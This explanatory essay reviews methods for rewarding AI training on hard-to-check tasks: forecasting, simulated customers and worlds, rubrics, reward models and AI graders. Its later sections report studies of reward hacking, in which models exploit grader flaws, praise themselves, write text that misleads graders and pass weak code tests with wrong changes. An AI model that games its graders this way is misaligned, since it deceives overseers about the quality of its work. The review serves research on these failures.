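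Live questions prevent most leaks, but their answers take time to arrive. ForecastBench takes 50 days to place a new system on its main leaderboard. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses live questions for training, with rewards based on real outcomes as they become known. This is practical for questions that close next week, but training on five-year forecasts would produce no rewards for the first five years.

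### Why hurricanes are easier

Hurricane forecasters get far better feedback. During a storm, the US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours, predicting the storm's position up to five days ahead. A ten-day storm therefore produces about forty forecasts, and within days the forecasters can measure each error in miles. The physics also doesn't change from year to year, so records of old storms remain useful.

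A forecast does not change a hurricane's path either. But if the Center predicts that a hurricane will hit Tampa, people board up windows and leave, so a forecast of the number of deaths could prove wrong because people believed it. Forecasts of markets and elections can also affect the outcome, because people react to them.

### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

A good forecaster may still be a poor adviser. For example, someone who can predict who will win an election may not be able to tell a campaign manager how many votes a different message would bring. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what would happen if something else happened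 first. The staff expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were behind the best superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an action causes, because observing is again different from intervening. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps the opposition win.

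A model trained to forecast founders' sales could likewise get excellent Brier scores by learning that people who enter the farm trade tend to know it well. It could still give bad advice to a newcomer.

This bias would disappear if founders chose among their ideas at random, as it would if funders awarded grants by lottery. Honest forecasts for every idea would also give the model its best expected score, because any of the forecasts could be the one that counts. But few founders would risk their savings on an idea chosen at random.

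The institute is instead using Freeciv, a free version of the computer strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, so they can score a forecast about any choice, including one the player rejected. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but he sees no obvious reason why causal questions should add more difficulty in one than in the other.

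## Simulated people and simulated worlds as a source of reward

If the founder had a simulated market, in which simulated farmers saw her offer and decided whether to order, she could test her ideas the way researchers replay a saved game of Freeciv. It takes 7,680 launches to tell a 12 per cent success rate from a 10 per cent one. If each simulated launch took a minute and a thousand ran at once, all of them would be finished in eight minutes.

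For this to work, the simulator has to predict how results change when she acts differently, including in ways that nobody has tried. Suppose similar companies have charged delivery fees between $10 and $30, and in that range a fee of p dollars brought 100 − p orders a week. A simulator built from these records predicts weekly fee income of p(100 − p) dollars, which peaks at $2,500 when the fee is $50. But real farmers drive to the dealer themselves if the fee is above $40. The simulator matches every record, yet a system trained in it would charge $50 and earn nothing. The best real fee is $40, which earns $2,400.

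### Games with human partners

A Go program does not have this problem, because the rules of the game fully define both the world and the reward. It can train by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that no opponent can beat also works against people.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and nobody gets far without help from others. Even in the version without messages, players have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. Agents that practise only with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that people don't share, and then fail to coordinate with human players.

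This happened in early research. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a network trained to imitate human games played Diplomacy reasonably like a person, but further reinforcement learning from that starting point made cooperation break down. The remedy was to keep human data in the training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an agent, Diplodocus, that learned by self-play while a penalty kept it close to a model of human play. In simplified form, it maximised

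expected score − λ × (distance from human play)

When λ is zero, this is ordinary self-play, and when λ is very large, the agent only copies people. Diplodocus played well with people, including experts, in a 200-game tournament. Earlier agents already had a perfect simulation of the rules, so what they lacked was knowledge of the other players.

### Robots and cars

Robot controllers trained in simulation routinely exploit differences between simulated and real physics, so they work less well on a real machine. Engineers call this the sim-to-real gap. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) lists two usual remedies. In system identification, engineers measure the real machine and adjust the simulator to match. In domain randomisation, they vary properties such as friction and weight at random, so that the controller has to work across a range of simulated worlds.

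Randomisation helps only if the real world lies within or close to the range the designers choose. Choosing that range is easier for tyre friction than for the behaviour of other drivers. Other drivers also react to what the car does, so a driving simulator needs simulated people as well as simulated physics.

### Simulated copies of real people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and the participants also answered surveys and took part in experiments. A language model then read each person's interview transcript and predicted their other answers.

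The best-known result is that simulations of people reached 85 per cent accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves, because people often change their own answers within two weeks. The share of answers the simulations got right is therefore lower. In a revision from November 2026 that uses Claude Opus 5.5, simulations based on interviews got 69.4 per cent of answers right and people repeated 79.5 per cent of their own, which gives a ratio of 87 per cent. Adding survey answers raised the raw accuracy to 72.8 per cent, while using only demographic facts about each person gave 60.4 per cent.

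A Columbia University study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), found much less agreement between simulated and real people. The researchers gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin" of that person. They then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On a measure of how close the answers were, the twins scored 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

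The two studies' results differ partly because they calculate correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared each person's real and simulated answers across all the questions. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared people, which is a harder test. Suppose nearly all farmers rate fast delivery 6 out of 7, low prices 5 and a loyalty card 2. A simulator that gives these three ratings for everyone will correlate strongly with each farmer's answers across the questions, but its ratings don't show which farmers are keenest on fast delivery.

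The questions also differed. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The Columbia studies asked about new situations, often further from anything the model had read about the person. Park and colleagues' simulations also did poorly at predicting choices in economic games played for real money. Those that used both interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28).

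The founder needs only total sales, so she doesn't have to know what each farmer will do. But the Columbia twins' averages were also wrong, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Peng and colleagues calculate that she would get roughly the same error by asking ten random people. Adding more twins would not help, because their errors are mostly in the same direction.

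### Predicting the effect of a change

Training depends most on whether a simulator predicts what happens when something changes. Park and colleagues tested this by repeating five published experiments with both real people and simulations of them. Simulated and real effect sizes were highly correlated (0.92), so the simulations distinguished large effects from small ones well. But the median simulated effect was 4.9 times as large as the real one.

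Exaggeration alone doesn't necessarily harm training, because the group formula for reinforcement learning divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by five changes nothing. Exaggeration would matter if the founder had to weigh extra sales against the cost of an advertisement. Simulating an effect that doesn't exist is worse, because a system trained on the simulation would learn to pursue that effect. In one of the five experiments, the real participants showed no significant effect, but simulations based only on demographics showed a positive one and simulations based only on surveys showed a negative one.

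Five experiments are a small sample, and the model may have read about them. Peng and colleagues found signs of this second problem. The twins showed the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected, strongly in a famous version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one. A simulator might therefore look accurate on well-known experiments and fail on a new product.

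### Simulated users as training partners

Developers already use simulated people to test and train AI assistants. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic these simulations are. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The same AI assistant served all of them.

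The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The simulated customers were polite, patient and unusually well prepared. Short messages made up 29 per cent of real customers' turns but 1 per cent of the turns GPT-4o wrote as a simulated customer. A person might write that they need help with a return, while a simulated customer would give a full name, an email address and an order number. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a similarly large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, but combining simulators with different weaknesses narrowed it.

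In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for training. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. AI graders scored each conversation, and 283 people later compared the resulting assistants on writing tasks.

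| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with an unfamiliar simulator based on human messages | Wins against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator based on human messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the score in that simulator by 20 points but made no detectable difference to real people. Training with the simulator based on human messages produced a real improvement. On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where correctness depends less on the user.

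On the same benchmark, the role-playing assistant won 55.4 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one, a gain that people did not detect. That weakens results such as those in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), where every assistant trained with a simulator improved on a version of this benchmark.

### How training finds a simulator's errors

A simulator can be fairly accurate overall and still mislead a system that searches it for the best action. Suppose the founder considers ten equally good products, and the simulator's estimates of their profits are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of $10,000. On average, the simulator will overestimate the profit of the product that looks best by about $15,000. If she considers a thousand such products, the overestimate grows to about $32,000. The simulator is just as accurate as before, but the largest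 overestimate among a thousand products tends to be larger than the largest among ten.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a general result. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′), but J_real(π′) > J_real(π)

Here J is a policy's expected total reward. When policies can vary continuously, such a pair always exists, apart from trivial cases, unless all policies rank in the same order in the simulator as in the real world. Looking only at nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

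Some of these mistakes are too small to matter, so the same work also calculates how far ahead a system can safely plan. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.01 and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11 steps, the simulated and real comparisons of two policies cannot differ by more than 1 in either direction. Extending this guarantee to 101 steps requires a δ of 0.0001, so planning about nine times as far takes a simulator a hundred times as accurate. This is a worst-case limit and many simulators will do better, but eighteen months of business decisions is a long horizon.

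Agents also exploit simulated users in practice. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents whose reward kept rising as they trained with one simulated user, while their performance with a different one fell. The agents had apparently learned which phrasings drew favourable replies. Training with a simulated user whose replies varied more made the agents more robust.

Agents can find such errors without any training. In *Memphis* (2026), a language model simulates a city with its shops and workers, and an agent has to get lamps made there. In an early version, one agent taped light strips inside cardboard tubes. It had never tested this design, but every lamp worked. The simulation was also inconsistent. In one trial the workers could not find the delivery address without the internet, so 14 finished lamps never arrived, but in another trial they found it easily. In response, the designers set many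 facts in advance and specified which worker would make which mistake.

### An experiment with a faulty simulator

An AI system might avoid this trap if it could notice a simulator's errors itself. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) tested this at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in *SciResearch-Eval*, which Clark summarised in *Import AI 482*. Nine models each had to work out the thermal properties of a plate of unknown material, such as how well it conducts heat. Each model received a simulator and the results of one heating experiment, and could design up to four more. Nobody told the models that the simulator might be wrong, but in some tasks it left out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate.

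For each property, the models had to give a range that they were 95 per cent sure contained the true value. The "real" plate was a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the true values exactly. When physics was missing, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true value 99 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 94 per cent. The figure was 62 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 56 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 and 49 per cent for Haiku 5.5, and lower for the older and open-weight models. Fable correctly named the missing physics in 89 per cent of attempts, Astra in 66 per cent and Opus in 35 per cent.

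Astra often succeeded without naming the cause, because it looked for conditions in which the simulator was accurate. In one practice task, the material conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simulator used a constant conductivity. Opus heated the plate strongly every time and reported a conductivity between 0.80 and 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the change in conductivity hardly mattered, and reported 0.68 to 0.72, close to the true value of 0.70.

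Telling the weaker Claude models to widen their ranges did not help, but Opus recovered when it reasoned for longer. At its second-highest effort setting, its ranges contained the truth 97 per cent of the time, although it wrote about 47,000 tokens per attempt instead of 3,500.

Even when the simulator lacked physics, Astra and the current Claude models always predicted a further measurement within their stated range, including the models that had the plate's properties wrong. Weston and colleagues conclude that a good fit is not evidence of a right answer.

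Clark takes the results as a sign that the strongest models can cope with unexpected faults in their equipment. That seems right for this kind of task, but the models could run real experiments and use physics to judge where the simulator was likely to be accurate, such as under gentle heating. The founder has no obvious equivalent condition in which simulated farmers are known to behave like real ones.

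### What small real trials can repair

In the delivery-fee example, charging $50 for a single week would expose the error. The founder could then correct the simulator, train again and test the fee the retrained system chooses. Such trials are most useful when they test actions the trained system would choose, which may be very different from those in the existing records. Similarly, Suh and colleagues suggest retraining simulators repeatedly, because an assistant's behaviour changes as it learns and users may respond in new ways. They also suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few turns, which leaves less time for errors to build up.

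Simulators can also reduce the need for testing with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many assistants in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds.

How many real answers a simulator can replace depends on how closely it tracks individuals. A standard statistical correction uses people who have answered a question to estimate their twins' error, then subtracts that error from the average of a much larger group of twins. If the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is r, the variance of the corrected estimate is 1 − r² times the variance with the people alone. The Columbia study's correlation of 0.20 gives a factor of 0.96, so 100 real answers plus any number of twins are about as precise as 104 real answers alone. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be about as precise as 278.

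A small trial, such as a week of orders at a new price, does not show how a rival will respond a year later. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a policy based on a model of past behaviour can fail because people adapt to the policy.

### Whether better models make better simulators

Peng and colleagues' results give little support to the objection, which they anticipate, that digital twins will improve as language models do. They tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 produced the highest correlation, 0.232. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that, outside the GPT series, models with better general ratings did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

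Many of those models are now more than a year old, but comparisons with newer ones are also mixed. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5. On new survey questions, Opus 5.5's error in predicting the distribution of answers was about 10 per cent lower. However, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for Opus 5.

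Training simulators on human data has helped more consistently. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, a larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant. But enlarging the model trained on human messages from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the resulting assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent on the benchmark. Park and colleagues also improved their survey predictions, from 72.8 to 75.2 per cent, by training a much smaller open-weight model on other participants' interviews and answers. More capable models may therefore make better simulators mainly when they have suitable records of human behaviour to learn from.

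Park and colleagues' economic games show how much a simulation's accuracy can depend on what those records contain. Given the same interviews, Opus 5.5 did no better than the much older GPT-4o, with an average error of 0.285 against 0.284. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The founder's question is more like the games than the survey, because a farmer who orders a gearbox has to pay for it.

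## Training experiments with rubrics, reward models and AI graders

Developers can use a judge's score as the reward instead of simulating the people who will react to a piece of work. The judge may be a reward model trained on people's choices or a language model given a list of criteria. Either can score attempts about as fast as training produces them, which avoids the long wait for results from a real launch. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, including work that the judge overrates.

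### From a list of criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on questions in medicine and science. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidity that fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150.

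A language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes a rubric, usually of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and these labels correspond to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training the policy writes 16 answers to each question. An AI grader decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

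r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Training with the group formula then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The table applies a shortened version of the rubric for this question to two invented answers. One recommends the full 780 units and shows the calculation. The other says only to give about 150 units at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

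| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with calculation | Short, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to give only part of the dose | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then lowers the dose for safety | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
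| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3, so the safe answer scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A strict grader gives the full-dose answer 0.38. A lenient grader that accepts half of the fourth criterion gives it 0.51, and training would then favour the dangerous answer.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. This worked slightly better than adding up the weights of the criteria an answer met, though a single mark makes it harder to see why an answer scored badly.

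### Reward models and reference answers

A learned reward model has no written criteria, only comparisons between answers. Training usually fits its scores R so that

P(answer i beats answer j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of comparisons. A reward model can learn to favour qualities that nobody thought to write down, but it can also learn a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Pan and colleagues point out that as training changes the policy, its answers become less like those in the comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

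Reference-based methods need no grader. The policy writes out its reasoning, and its reward is the probability it then gives to a reference answer that someone has already written. If the reference answer has a probability of 60 per cent after one line of reasoning and 20 per cent after another, the first earns three times the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that with one such method, RLPR, a correct answer to a general question outscored a wrong one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a rule-based checker. These methods still give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and they don't help the founder, who has no reference answer.

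### Gains over simpler rewards

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
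| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but nearly two thirds of the improvement on HealthBench, from 23.9 to 35.9 per cent, came from giving the grader a reference answer. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and in this test. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is better evidence because it has an answer key. There, the best rubric method did up to 7 per cent better than training on marks out of ten.

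In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions for a search engine. They wanted to improve search at the investment company Vanguard, where judging whether a query is good takes expertise, but their experiment used Natural Questions, a public set of questions with known answers, instead of financial documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria.

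When the reward recorded only whether the search found the answer, scores differed within just 6.5 per cent of the groups of eight rewrites, so the model learned nothing from the other groups. With the full reward, scores differed within about 44 per cent of groups. The rubric contributed little to this increase, because the figure had already reached 41.4 per cent without it, using a reward that graded how high the answer appeared in the results and penalised badly formed rewrites.

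But that graded measure alone barely improved the search. The answer appeared in the top three results for 71.94 per cent of questions, compared with 71.91 per cent without any rewriting. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.0 per cent, so expert judgement helped mainly by guiding the training better. The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, because a program measured it by checking the search results for the known answer.

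The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used automatic answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. In that work, the combination did better than either method alone.

### When a higher score means worse work

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimises a reward model too hard, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements for this was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the standard of true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. When they then optimised answers against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

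They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from where they started. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n sampling, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

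Suppose the founder generates n versions of her sales page and uses a reward model to choose one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α = 1, β = 0.25, and the proxy score equal d.

| Pages to choose from | Proxy score of the chosen page | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, when she has about 150 pages to choose from. Choosing from 60,000 pages gets her a worse page than choosing from ten, although its score is more than twice as high.

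This fall suggests that the highest-scoring answers include a kind that the proxy systematically overrates. Ordinary random error would not produce it. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, though by less than the difference in their scores.

Gao and colleagues found that using larger proxy reward models and training them on more comparisons reduced the problem. In their experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model did not raise the best achievable quality and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

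Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, the gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The formula fitted the experiments well, in which a 70-billion-parameter model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, more comparisons soon add little. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

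The formula also gives a rough guide to how hard to optimise: K should grow at the same rate as log M. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation does harm. The formula doesn't quite refute them, because it gives a rate of growth rather than an exact stopping point, and because the experiments behind it again used a large model's assessment as the measure of true quality.

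### How training exploits rubrics and graders

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether written criteria, which anyone can read, are harder to cheat than a reward model. They planted flaws in the grader. Depending on the flaw, an answer earned an extra 0.5 for containing certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout. They tried each flaw on two sets of tasks and also recorded the score without the bonus.

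In six of the eight runs, the model began exploiting the flaw after between 68 and 478 training steps. Its total reward then kept climbing while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. Rewarding self-praise did the most damage on medical questions. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training with a normal grader, but fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Models found a flaw sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers, because training already reinforced that feature. The researchers suspect that the other two runs showed no hacking because the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to find by chance.

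Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied graders with their natural flaws. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies then checked the results. In medicine, among the criteria that the weak grader had newly begun to mark as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

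The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, as the lenient grader did in the bicarbonate example. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their grader.

A better grader does not make up for a poor rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel rated the model's answers higher after training on 85.8 per cent of questions when using the rubrics, but higher before training on 78.4 per cent when judging overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

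Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. About 90 per cent of the weight in their rubrics went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent to avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can go wrong. HealthBench also gives 76 per cent of its weight to including something, so part of the improvement that Gunjal and colleagues measured there may come from longer answers. However, the panel's judgements without a rubric are also opinions, and a doctor might value completeness more than the panel did.

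In creative writing, strong graders can fail together. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller graders to imitate it. When the small graders scored immediately, models trained with them showed the familiar pattern of rising rewards and falling quality. When the graders reasoned before scoring, the trained models also earned very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

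When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model, which had 8 billion parameters, had learned to get high marks by avoiding the task and writing text that misled graders. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 graded, the model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90 per cent of the time. Newer graders may resist this trick, but agreement between two graders is weak evidence of quality if the same text can mislead both.

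### Random errors and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi's review helps to explain why some faulty rewards work and others ruin training. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability f₊ and rejects a correct one with probability f₋. If these errors are random, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

With error rates of one in ten, J is 0.8, so noise of that size shrank the gap between two kinds of product launch from 2 points to 1.6. Learning slows but can continue as long as J is above zero. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the review describes, a model scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. Some other models were much less robust to this kind of noise.

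Errors that a model can trigger on purpose are more dangerous than random ones. Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe a grader is to train on, because a grader that is almost always right can fail completely if its few mistakes follow a pattern. One that is wrong at random a fifth of the time may still be usable. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

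Tests of computer code contain exploitable errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 audit by Rajan, in which an automated attacker searched for code changes that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. This figure comes from a deliberate search, and models don't always exploit such gaps. In an experiment by Zhang, weak tests raised the reward during training by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged.

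Project maintainers may not want code even when it is correct. By Reed's figure, they would reject almost half of the submissions that pass the tests. They also have to read the code and keep it working for years, and the tests do not measure how easy that will be. The gap between what is checked and what is wanted is narrower with proof checkers. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the given formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

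### Expert judgement as the standard

Apart from the multiple-choice test and the search results, the experiments with rubrics and AI graders mostly used another grader or a panel to measure success. They can show that training brought a model closer to what judges approve of. None of the medical experiments followed patients, so they cannot show whether the training would help anyone recover faster.

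A model trained on investors' criteria for business plans could learn to meet all of them without getting better at choosing products that sell.

Defenders of these methods can reply that much human work is also judged by expert opinion. A senior lawyer approves a contract years before it is tested in court, and most contracts never are. Hospitals have senior doctors review junior doctors' notes. If an AI system satisfies the same reviewers as a good employee, it can do much of the same job. AI graders also come fairly close to the standard of expert judgement before models are trained against them. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the AI graders on their panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders agree with one another.

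This argument is good where experts have been able to learn from accurate feedback, but weaker for investors, who see few results and see them late. A training run also differs from an employee, who hands in one draft and usually cares about more than the reviewer's mark. Training produces many thousands of drafts and reinforces whatever scores well, so a blind spot that hardly matters when a senior doctor reviews a colleague's notes can come to dominate what a model writes.

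Experts could inspect the work during training, but they might have to do it often. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step did not prevent the worst failures. Preventing them took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the text that triggered the faulty checker's error. If a panel of doctors has to do the trusted checks, checking that often would again make training slow and expensive.

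## Progress on hard-to-check tasks, and transfer from checkable ones

Developers would need fewer simulated customers and AI graders if skill gained in mathematics and code spread to other work. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that every capability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Toby Ord, who calculated how little information reinforcement learning gets from each attempt, expects hard-to-check tasks to follow a separate curve that levels off lower. Anthropic grants that more data and computing might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, but thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

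### What would tell one curve from two

Early scores can't settle the matter. Suppose that low scores on a test double once per period, and that growth slows as scores approach a ceiling of C per cent:

score = C / (1 + C × 2⁻ᵗ)

Here t is the number of periods since the score was about 1 per cent.

| Periods | Score with a ceiling of 100% | Score with a ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
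| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 |
| 6 | 39 | 28 |
| 8 | 72 | 42 |
| 10 | 91 | 48 |

After four periods the curves are only 2 points apart, less than the sampling error of many benchmarks. A score of 15 per cent is therefore almost no help in predicting the ceiling, even if the score rose quickly.

To tell whether a hard-to-check skill is lagging or has a lower ceiling, researchers would need to give successive models the same test, with the same grader, until scores are well past halfway. They would also need to give those models a checkable test. If the hard-to-check skill stays a fixed number of months behind the checkable one, it is lagging. If it levels off while the checkable one keeps improving, Ord is right. Researchers would also need to estimate the best possible score, because errors in the graders' judgements can hold scores down even when models keep getting better.

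Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks in its internal data rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. However, another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time, so these figures are limited evidence of progress on hard-to-check tasks.

A second comparison comes closer to testing judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a detour. It gave various models the work up to that point, and each proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which was also given the rest of the session, then chose between the model's proposal and the researcher's. Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

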